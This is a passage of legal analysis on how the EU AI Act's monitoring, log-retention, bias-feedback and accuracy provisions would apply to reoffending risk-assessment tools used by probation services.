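The EU AI Act's monitoring duties will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Giving providers this duty suits outcome feedback better than relying on the people who use the scores. In 2022, Van Dijck thought users would find it practically impossible to evaluate these tools in the way the Act expected.

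A provider may struggle to get the data, however. Article 72 does not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, including prisons and probation services. The Act defines such data as information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings, and releasing anonymous reoffending figures from closed cases would rarely do that. But a cautious probation service could still use the exception to refuse.

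The Act also requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a tool that predicts reoffending over two years, because if a probation service deleted its records then, nobody could later match the scores to what happened. The requirement that the period suit the system's purpose supports keeping logs for longer, though data protection law also limits how long an authority may keep personal data.

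Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after they enter use. Most risk scores have fixed formulas that their providers revise every few years. These scores appear to fall outside the rule, even though the same feedback loop can develop more slowly. Article 10 partly fills the gap. It requires providers that train models to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, so it would apply when a provider retrains a tool.

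The Act is vaguer about when to abandon a tool. A provider must correct, withdraw or disable a system that does not comply, but the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Van Dijck suggested a clearer test, which would require a provider to show that its tool predicts significantly better than a simple model and better than people do. A provider could compare its tool with a simple model using ordinary outcome data, but selective labels would make the comparison with people harder.
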